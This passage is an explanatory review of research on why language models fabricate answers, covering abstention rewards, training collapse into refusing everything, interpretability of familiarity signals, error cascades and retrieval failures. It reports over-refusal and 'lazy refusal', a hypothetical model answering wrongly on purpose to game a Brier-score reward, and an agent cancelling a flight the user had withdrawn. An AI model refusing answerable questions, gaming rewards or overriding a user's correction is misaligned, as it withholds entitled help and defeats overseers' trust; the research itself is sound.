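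Under the error penalty, Qwen lost about half of its correct answers. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "abstention trap". Early in training, most groups of responses that include abstentions contain wrong answers and no right ones, so nearly all of them push the model towards abstaining before it has learned to find the correct answers it is capable of giving. Their alternative rewards abstention only if every other response in the group is wrong, and penalises it if any response is right. They also begin with a stage in which part of the data has a plain right-or-wrong reward. With this method, Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly. It made more errors than under the simple penalty but gave more correct answers than before training.

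The size of the reward for abstaining matters too. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and various rewards for "I don't know". At a reward of 0.3, Qwen3 4B abstained on 41% of the questions. Its errors fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 65.4% to 48.0%. Granite 3.3 2B answered "I don't know" to every question.

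Part of the difference is arithmetic. With these rewards, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 65%. Qwen3 was right on about two-thirds of the questions when it had to answer them all, and Granite on less than half. But a model that could pick out its own best answers would still have given those, and Granite gave none. (The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences between settings mean little.)

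Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics. Before training, its output was almost never "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had no abstentions to reward and its abstention rate stayed at zero. Fine-tuning it first on examples whose answer was "I don't know" got it to abstain, but it then solved fewer problems.

### When a penalty makes a model refuse everything

Granite's collapse may not be due to its small size. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that an error penalty can push a model towards refusing every question, including ones it would answer correctly. The proof assumes that answering every question loses points on average, that the model chooses between answering and abstaining as a separate action, and that its decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters. The model then learns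 to refuse from hard questions and applies this to easy ones too.

Developers usually rely on a KL penalty to prevent this kind of drift. This is an extra training term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. The proof shows why it fails here. If a is the probability that the model answers, the effects of the reward and the KL penalty are both multiplied by a(1 − a). This factor falls from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.0001 at a = 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no signal from the reward or the penalty to start again.

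The team then produced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mix of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7B model, the collapse lasted roughly 6,000 steps before the model began answering again.

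GRPO can also weaken the penalty for wrong answers. It divides each score by the spread of scores within the group, so if a group contains one answer and 63 abstentions, that answer has the same weight in training whether it scored +1 or −9. When answers are this rare, a large penalty works like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold the model learns moves to 50%. A developer who set a penalty of 4.5, for a threshold of about 82%, would then be training the model to answer when it is only 60% sure.

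Che and colleagues propose keeping the threshold out of training. The model always answers and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the system later withholds the answer if c is below the threshold. In training, the reward for the reported confidence is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this rule, known as the Brier score, the expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability of being right.

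If the Brier score were the whole reward, a model could score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.4 scores 0.76 on average, but one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports a confidence of 0 scores 1. The training therefore adds a separate reward of more than one point for a correct answer. With this method, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to around 80%.

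Error penalties can still work. Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1 and got large improvements without a collapse. Che and colleagues built their question mixtures so that answering everything would lose points, tested one family of models, and restricted the first word of each response to either answering or refusing. They also read the model's confidence from its internal state, so having the model state its confidence in text remains untested. But their experiments show that a scoring rule that is right for a perfectly rational test-taker can still train a real model badly.

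Models can also abstain as a shortcut, because refusing takes less work than a search with several steps. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models to search for information, calls this bias "lazy refusal". The paper varies the reward for abstaining according to the model's estimated chance of answering each question.

### Questions that have no answer

The experiments described so far used questions with a known answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied questions that nobody could answer, such as a mathematics problem with a necessary number deleted. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

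All four models refused unanswerable questions less often after this training. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems to refusing 8%. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing those. It then refused 85% of the word problems and 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although all the training problems were mathematical.

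Accuracy fell moderately on two tests, from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on 40 competition problems, and stayed at 72% on a broader test. The remedy barely worked for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, which refused only 4% of the word problems until the share of unanswerable training problems rose to 30%.

All the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual test. The mathematics results are therefore better evidence than the 99% figure that the models could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. But recognising an unanswerable mathematics problem is different from recognising a birthday the model does not know, because the model can find what is missing by reading the problem carefully.

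### Teaching a model facts it did not know

Like reinforcement learning, the post-training stage called supervised fine-tuning can encourage guessing. In this stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. If an example gives a fact that the model doesn't have in its weights, the model may learn to answer whether or not it has anything to base the answer on.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on new facts affects hallucination. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, hallucination decreased at first during fine-tuning and later increased.

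When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on correct answers, the models made many more errors. Without documents, Llama's error rate rose from 53.1% to 75.2% and Qwen's from 61.4% to 78.7%, and both models gave slightly fewer correct answers. With retrieved documents, the error rates rose less, by about 5 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen. This fits the researchers' view that the increase probably comes from answers the model has no basis for.

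Their experiment can't confirm it, because the training examples also never showed a model abstaining. In another version, they sampled 256 responses to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". After fine-tuning on this version, Llama's error rate was 33.5% instead of 75.2%, and Qwen's was 11.3% instead of 78.7%. But this version both removed the unfamiliar facts and added examples of abstention, so either change could have lowered the error rates. Both models also gave fewer correct answers than before any fine-tuning, with Qwen's accuracy falling from 22.7% to 9.8%.

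### False statements that training reinforces

Penalising wrong answers does not discourage false statements in the reasoning that leads to a right answer. Current models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and training usually scores only the final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives an example in which a model places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts the claim, and then correctly gives Mount Everest as its answer. Because the final answer is right, training makes the whole text more probable, including the false claim about Arizona.

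Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether models retain such statements. They trained six open models on two sets of knowledge questions, collected false statements from reasoning that had led to a correct answer, and turned each one into a multiple-choice question. They then compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded it. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, but by only 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set, so a general change in the model's confidence can't explain the effect.

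The models retained false statements they had retracted almost exactly as well as those they had not. The effect was strongest for hard questions. This may be because GRPO gives a correct response more weight when few others in its group are correct, and so gives more weight to any false statements in it. Most of the increase remained after a second round of training, and a KL penalty reduced it by only about half a point.

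The models also became less likely to abstain. When the researchers added "None of the above" as the correct option, models chose it less often after the false statement had been rewarded, by an average of 7.2 percentage points. The largest fall, from 41.6% to 24.0%, was for Qwen3 30B on questions about a set of stories and articles.

The increase of about five points is modest, and choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. However, the models also assigned higher probability to the false statements themselves, a measure closer to ordinary use. False statements were also common, appearing in 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning, depending on the model and the questions, according to the language model that checked them.

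The finding complicates the account of guessing, because a model that invents a detail during training may later have that detail in its weights, and can then state it more confidently and be less likely to abstain. Scoring every sentence of the reasoning might prevent this, but it would be expensive and could discourage models from trying out ideas and rejecting them, which helps in mathematics and programming.

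### How much do incentives explain about current models?

In the small models, changing the reward shifted the abstention rate by tens of percentage points, so incentives could account for differences as large as those between current commercial models. Whether they do is harder to establish, because published figures, including the SimpleQA comparison, come from finished models that differ in size, training data and method as well as in rewards. The similar accuracy of the two models in the SimpleQA comparison suggests that the newer one mainly became more willing to abstain, but doesn't show why.

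Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a change in the other direction. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. This is roughly what would happen if a model knew the same amount but answered when less confident, though again the card's summary doesn't give a cause.

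If two models have the same knowledge and judge it equally well, the one that guesses more will get more questions right and more wrong. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, Claude Fable 5.2 gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Claude Opus 5.5. A different threshold for guessing can't explain that gap, so Fable 5.2 must either know more or judge its own knowledge better.

Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2 show the trade-off, and which one scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, Fable 5.2 scores about 67 and Argon about 46. At a penalty of 3 they are nearly level, and at a penalty of 9 Argon scores about 30 and Fable 5.2 about −29. Argon is therefore the better choice for someone who would rather have no answer than one with less than a 90% chance of being right, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

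## What happens inside a model when it fabricates?

A model that gives a wrong birthday may lack the right date, or it may have the date but not use it. The two cases need different remedies, since better prompting can't extract a fact the model lacks. The wrong answers look the same in both cases, so researchers have searched the network's internal activity for the difference.

### Reading and changing internal activity

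A language model represents each token it processes as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Each of the model's 26 layers updates them, and the final version determines which token is likely to come next. Unlike the weights, the activations change with every input.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. To build one, a researcher might run the model on many real and invented names, then find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for real names and low for invented ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new names. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen invented one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Researchers have built probes for many properties, including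 how a model evaluates the statistics in a source.

Probe results are correlational. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers get causal evidence by changing the model's activations. In steering, they add a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model is writing. The direction might be the difference between the average activations for real and invented names. If adding it makes the model refuse, and adding random patterns of the same size doesn't, the direction can cause refusals. But it may not be what causes them in ordinary use, especially if the researchers had to add far more of it than normally occurs.

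### Familiar names and the default to decline

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost exclusively on known entities and others almost exclusively on unknown ones, across all four entity types. One of the "unknown" components responds to the misspelt name "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

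These components can control refusals. Boosting the unknown-entity component made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question in the test, and removing its direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Boosting the known-entity component had a smaller effect overall, but it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The boosts were also very large, about twice the size of the activations themselves.

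The researchers had found the components in the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusals to an existing familiarity signal. The signal also affects retrieval. Attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, normally carry facts from the name to the point where the answer begins. Boosting the unknown-entity component made these heads attend less to the name.

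In 2025 Anthropic traced more of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which replaces part of the network with a more readable substitute trained to imitate it. Researchers then draw an "attribution graph" showing which components, called "features", influence which others on a given prompt. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by intervening on that model.

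One test question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the chat format, the model completed the sentence with pickleball. In a chat it apologised and declined. The graphs suggest the following steps:

1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards declining. This happens whatever the question is.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the push.
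3. If the model has facts about the person, as it does for Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the other two groups, and the model answers "basketball".

On this account, the model declines by default but answers when a name is familiar. The researchers' interventions mostly supported this. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave a hesitant answer. However, boosting the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the changes generally had to be much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

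Such a mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't have the fact the user wants. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined. Some "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

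The name was apparently familiar enough to turn off the default, but the model didn't have a correct title to give. That makes half-known names riskier than unknown ones. The intervention is causal evidence about this one question, but it can't show how many of a model's errors arise the same way.

### Replications and a challenge

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found an even stronger effect in the newer Gemma 4 12B, using Polish questions about athletes. Without steering, the model refused 24% of questions about well-known athletes and 73% of those about obscure or invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for the well-known athletes to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals for the obscure or invented ones to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who didn't exist. Random patterns of the same size never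 produced a refusal, but they reduced the text to nonsense, so they are a fairly weak control. The study used only 42 names per group and steered throughout each answer. It doesn't claim to have shown that the model's own familiarity signal normally influences its refusals.

Besides Gemma, the study included three model families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3. In the largest model of each of the four families, a probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the spelling reached 0.79, so some of this separation may come from the form of the names. Despite this signal, the three non-Gemma models didn't refuse once in 1,600 answers each.

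Even Gemma's refusals don't depend only on familiarity. It declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities, which Brzezinka interprets as a policy of caution about biographies. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise names, found that refusals rose as recognition fell, but that some models never refused and always produced a confident biography. Familiarity signals seem to be common, but whether a model refuses in response to them depends on how developers trained it.

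*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe separated questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1 from the fifth layer onwards. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Steering the model along a direction that separated the two groups perfectly reduced refusals instead of increasing them. Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder component for unrecognised names by up to 50 times didn't change the refusal rate.

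Ferrando and colleagues got the same model to refuse almost every time, which appears to conflict with Galeone and colleagues' result. The choice of component may explain the difference. Galeone and colleagues amplified one in layer 22 of 26, whereas the most general components in the earlier study were in the middle layers, where a change can affect more of the network. The two teams also used different questions.

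Galeone and colleagues did find a direction that changed the model's answers, by mixing a little of a "refusal" direction into one that detects invented names. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. The tests were small, with 30 questions in each invented group, but they show that few of the many directions that can detect an invented name also control the answer. A probe that detects invented names perfectly is therefore poor evidence about why a model fabricates.

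### Errors with and without the knowledge

A familiar name is only indirect evidence that a model has the answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested for the answer directly by asking Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each question six times, after showing three example questions with answers. A model counted as having the knowledge if all six answers were right, and as lacking it if none was. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. Each model had the knowledge for about two-thirds of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and lacked it for about 30%.

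The researchers then repeated the questions with different instructions. The models had previously answered each question correctly six times out of six, but now got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the instructions. Some of the instructions were ordinary. For example, when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear, which is correct, to the arctic fox.

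Some of these errors may come from the prompt's format, because the new prompts had one worked example instead of three. The finding still matters for anyone who tests a model's knowledge with one prompt and uses the model with another. The models also failed on mostly different questions. Where two models both had the knowledge, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether errors a model makes despite knowing the answer differ from those it makes without knowing it. They steered the models towards the activations that accompany correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only when the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13–21% of the errors made despite knowledge and about 5–7% of those made without it. This is causal evidence that the two categories differ, although steering failed to correct most errors of either kind.

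Models were confident in between 9% and 43% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the questions and how confidence was measured. A confidence threshold would not stop these answers. In the tests, methods based on confidence worked well on hallucinations in general but much less well on these cases. Probes of the models' activations worked better on them.

Probes are less reliable for errors that draw on real knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. It distinguishes errors based on real associations with the subject from errors with no such basis. Training a model to refuse generalised poorly to the association-based errors, with refusal rates of only 28–33%. The Karpathy answer looks like an association-based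 error, since the paper it named is in the right field.

A model can also recognize a fact as true without being able to produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, including that "Hoibalbali" cures "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease. During training, the models could confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure before they could name it when asked what cures the disease. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

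The researchers controlled the models' training data, so they could show that training opens and reopens this gap. They found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, but that evidence is correlational because it relies on how widely the web covers each topic. The gap complicates the division in HACK, which would classify a fact as missing knowledge if a model could confirm it but never produce it. Such facts might explain why steering corrected a few errors in that category.

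### Recognising an unsolvable problem without saying so

Llama 3.1 8B was asked how many licence plates can have two different letters followed by two different digits if the two letters must also be the same. No plate can meet these conditions. The model worked through the problem and answered 1,170, although a probe of its activations classified the problem as unsolvable.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) gave seven models 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by deleting a necessary detail or adding a contradiction. It trained a "knowledge" probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and a "verbalisation" probe to predict whether the response treated it as solvable. The probes' directions overlapped only partly. On unsolvable problems, fabricated answers and abstentions differed more on the verbalisation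 probe than on the knowledge probe.

The researchers take this to mean that a model often represents a problem as unsolvable but fails to say so. Some of the difference comes from the method, though, because they trained the verbalisation probe to distinguish responses that attempt a solution from responses that declare the problem unsolvable. It should therefore separate fabrications from abstentions well. The knowledge probe is also much less reliable in some models, with an AUROC of 0.66 in Llama 3.1 8B. Its training labels record whether the problem was solvable, not what the model had worked out.

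A second result is harder to explain this way. When the prompt warned that the problem was probably unsolvable, the models abstained more often, and mainly the verbalisation probe's reading changed. In Gemma 4 31B, only that reading changed in 55% of cases, and only the knowledge probe's reading changed in 8%. The warning apparently made the model more likely to call the problem unsolvable without much improving its recognition that it was. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, reports a similar separation for questions more generally.

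In Qwen3 4B, steering along the two directions increased abstention on unsolvable problems, but at high strengths the model also refused 60–80% of the solvable ones, up from about 1%. Steering only at the tokens where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem avoided most of these false refusals. The method also worked in Qwen3 30B. In Gemma and Llama, steering changed the probe readings but had no measurable effect on abstention. The evidence that these directions control abstention is therefore causal only for the Qwen models, and remains correlational for the licence-plate answer, which came from Llama.

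### How one error leads to others

When a model writes a false statement, it becomes part of the context for the rest of the output. If a biography wrongly says that a chemist was born in Lyon, the model is more likely to write next that the chemist went to a French school. The model can carry its own error forward in the same way as a mistake in a user's document.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how errors accumulate in long answers, using a language model with web search to check each claim. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters (weights), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. This ratio rose with model size, reaching 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models still made fewer errors. After a supported claim, the chance that the next was unsupported fell from 74%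 in the smallest model to 29% in the 8B model. After an unsupported claim, it fell from about 80% to about 50%, calculated from those ratios.

Errors also became more common towards the end of an answer. These are the results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts:

| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported claims overall |
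|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 48% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 41% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 35% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 25% |

The largest model's answers contain the fewest unsupported claims overall, but they deteriorate most in relative terms, partly because they start from such a low error rate. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is therefore misleading. Still, an accurate opening is weaker evidence about the rest of the answer than it seems.

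These measurements are correlational. Two neighbouring claims may both be wrong because they concern the same obscure part of a topic, not because one error led to the other. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but errors could still cluster where an answer covers a harder part of its topic.

Chakrabarti provides causal evidence about part of the process by intervening while a model writes. The method runs a stronger model alongside the one writing the answer and compares the probabilities the two give each possible next token. Where these differ sharply, it makes tokens with unusually large or small disagreement less likely, while keeping the average disagreement the same. Across six models from three families, this reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. Applying it only between one unsupported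 claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the follow-on errors.

So the choices a model makes after an error affect how many more errors it makes. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first false claim, which would require replacing it with a true one and letting the model continue. The stronger model also helps decide which tokens to avoid, so some of the improvement may come from its better knowledge. Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what such a correction could achieve, not as a method ready for use.

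The later errors are also harder to detect from the model's own uncertainty. In the Qwen3 models, uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first unsupported claim and halved within one token, while the disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers repeatedly, was 28–34% lower on the unsupported claims that directly followed than on the first one. These later claims were nearly four times as common as first ones, so a detector that relies on the model's uncertainty has a weaker signal for most of the errors.

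## Why do models add unsupported content when the documents are in front of them?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to supply facts that a model's weights lack. A search program compares the user's question with a collection of documents and puts the best-matching passages in the model's context before the model writes its answer. A typical system splits the documents into chunks of a paragraph or two and supplies about five of them.

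Giving a model documents helps a great deal. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. On the answerable questions, average accuracy rose from 24.3% without documents to 68.5% with five retrieved passages. But the search program looks for passages that closely resemble the question, and these may not answer it. Also, nothing in the way a model produces text confines its answer to the passages or checks that they are true.

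### Distorted, outdated and invented details

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) examined conversations in which a model acts as an agent, looking up records and making bookings for a user, and found three recurring kinds of false statement.

In the first kind, the model distorts a value in its input. For example, a tool returned an appointment slot that ended at 2:00 AM, but the model told the user that the slot ran "from 1:35 AM to 02:00 PM".

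In the second, the model follows information that a later part of the context has replaced. A user asked an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then immediately corrected the request to the hotel only. The agent cancelled the flight anyway and reported that it had. A model that quotes last year's price list when this year's is also in the context makes the same mistake.

The third kind is invention, where nothing in the context supports the statement. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score they need and whether their average grade is high enough. The assistant's reference material covers only the first two questions. If the assistant supplies a plausible minimum grade, the student can't tell which part of the answer came from the material.

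Tang and colleagues' collection shows that distorted and outdated details, unlike invented ones, have an origin that an investigator can find, though often not in one step. Searching the conversation once for the source of a false statement scored only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but repeating the search from each turn it had found raised the score to 0.66. The collection can't show how common each kind of detail is, because a language model chose the statements to include and was instructed to look for hallucinations.

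### When the documents don't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient. Because the answer only has to be plausible, a passage that clearly gives a wrong answer also counts as sufficient.

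By this definition, 55.4% of the contexts in Musique, a widely used test whose questions require combining several facts, were insufficient. A bad search can't be the reason, because the passages come with the test. Models from 2024 often gave wrong answers to questions with insufficient context instead of abstaining. But they also got 35–62% of these questions right, mostly from parametric knowledge and partly through lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers. A system that refused whenever the context was insufficient would lose all of those correct answers.

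Models given sufficient context still made errors, and they usually hallucinated more often than they abstained. The wording of the question can also matter. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) kept the documents fixed and searched for rewordings that preserved a question's meaning but made the answer less faithful. These rewordings reduced GPT-5-mini's faithfulness by up to 50%. That is a worst case found by deliberate search, so an ordinary rewording should do much less harm.

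Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less once they had documents, and they suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. Two studies from October 2026, DeclineCraft and *MuninAI*, found the opposite. DeclineCraft includes 300 questions about items added to the game after the date of the documents and, as far as the team could establish, after the models' training. *MuninAI* describes a research assistant that supplies scientific abstracts.

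| Study and model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| Joren and colleagues, GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Thakur and colleagues, average over 27 models, unanswerable questions only | 17.1% | 56.4% |
| *MuninAI*, Qwen3.6 | 22.6% | 74.9% |
| *MuninAI*, Qwen3.8 | 4.0% | 49.8% |

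These results conflict less than they appear to. Joren and colleagues used questions that have answers, and the documents contained many of those answers, so abstention should have fallen. Their percentages combine cases where a correct answer replaced an abstention with the harmful cases where a wrong answer did. In the *MuninAI* test, abstaining was often a mistake. When the search missed the right abstract, the Qwen models abstained, even though they had answered some of those questions correctly without any abstracts.

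DeclineCraft is the better evidence of whether a model will say that the documents lack an answer, because abstention is the right response to all 300 of its questions. One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the retrieved passages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the item wasn't recognised and would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as abstention, because the model had no basis for saying that the item didn't exist.

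Documents helped, but models still failed to abstain on more than four in ten of the unanswerable questions. When models could request up to two further rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). GPT-OSS 120B, for instance, at first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after another search it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra passages from that of the prompt that offered them, but the example plausibly shows how a related passage can lead to an unsupported answer.

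Larger models answered more accurately but were not significantly better at abstaining when the documents lacked the answer. Training models to abstain worked, but it also led them to decline answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, which was trained this way, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of the same skills in Japanese and English, also found that many models filled gaps with plausible but ungrounded content and that some, particularly small ones, abstained when the answer was there.

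### Telling the model to keep to the documents

Models fill some of these gaps because nobody has told them not to. Mohammadi tested this in a small pilot with 30 cases and two models. Each question had three parts, and the reference material covered one, two or all of them. The gaps were easy to fill with plausible guesses. In one case, the material stated that a migrant pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the surcharge pays for, so a model might conclude that healthcare is free once the surcharge is paid.

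Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. At least for simple cases like these, the models could detect the gaps but had been filling them by default.

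The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. "Most programmes require 6.5" became an unqualified statement that the required score is 6.5, and "many job sites prohibit bots" became "no". Exaggerations are hard to count. Haiku, as the judge, flagged an unsupported addition of some kind in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. A stronger model flagged 17% and 19% of the same answers. Mohammadi's labels agreed only moderately with the judges on such cases, so the near-zero rates for filling gaps are much more reliable than any figure for exaggeration.

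### When an image is missing

A user may also refer to a picture that never reached the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test of this using CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI removed the charts from the prompts but kept the questions, which still presupposed a chart. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

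### When a document is wrong

Instructing a model to abstain works far less well when the context contains a false answer than when it contains no answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) asked three small models the same questions with different sets of passages. In one set, the passages were on the right topic but none contained the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one. For example, a passage about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you" named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

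When told to abstain if the context lacked the information, the models answered at most 3% of the questions whose passages had no answer. They answered 41.6% of the questions with an altered passage. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about the passages first made little difference.

The instruction is to check whether the context contains enough information, and the altered passage does. It would also count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. To catch the error, a model needs other evidence, such as its parametric knowledge. Setiawan had the model answer again without the passages and abstain if the two answers conflicted. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers, because small models are often wrong when they answer from memory.

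### False details planted in a question

The false statement can also come from the user. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, checked by physicians, each containing one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. The invented details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

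The rates ranged from 50% to 82%. One model described Helkand Disease, which doesn't exist, as a rare genetic disorder that causes intestinal malabsorption and diarrhoea. An answer like this repeats the user's false premise that the disease exists and adds symptoms the model made up.

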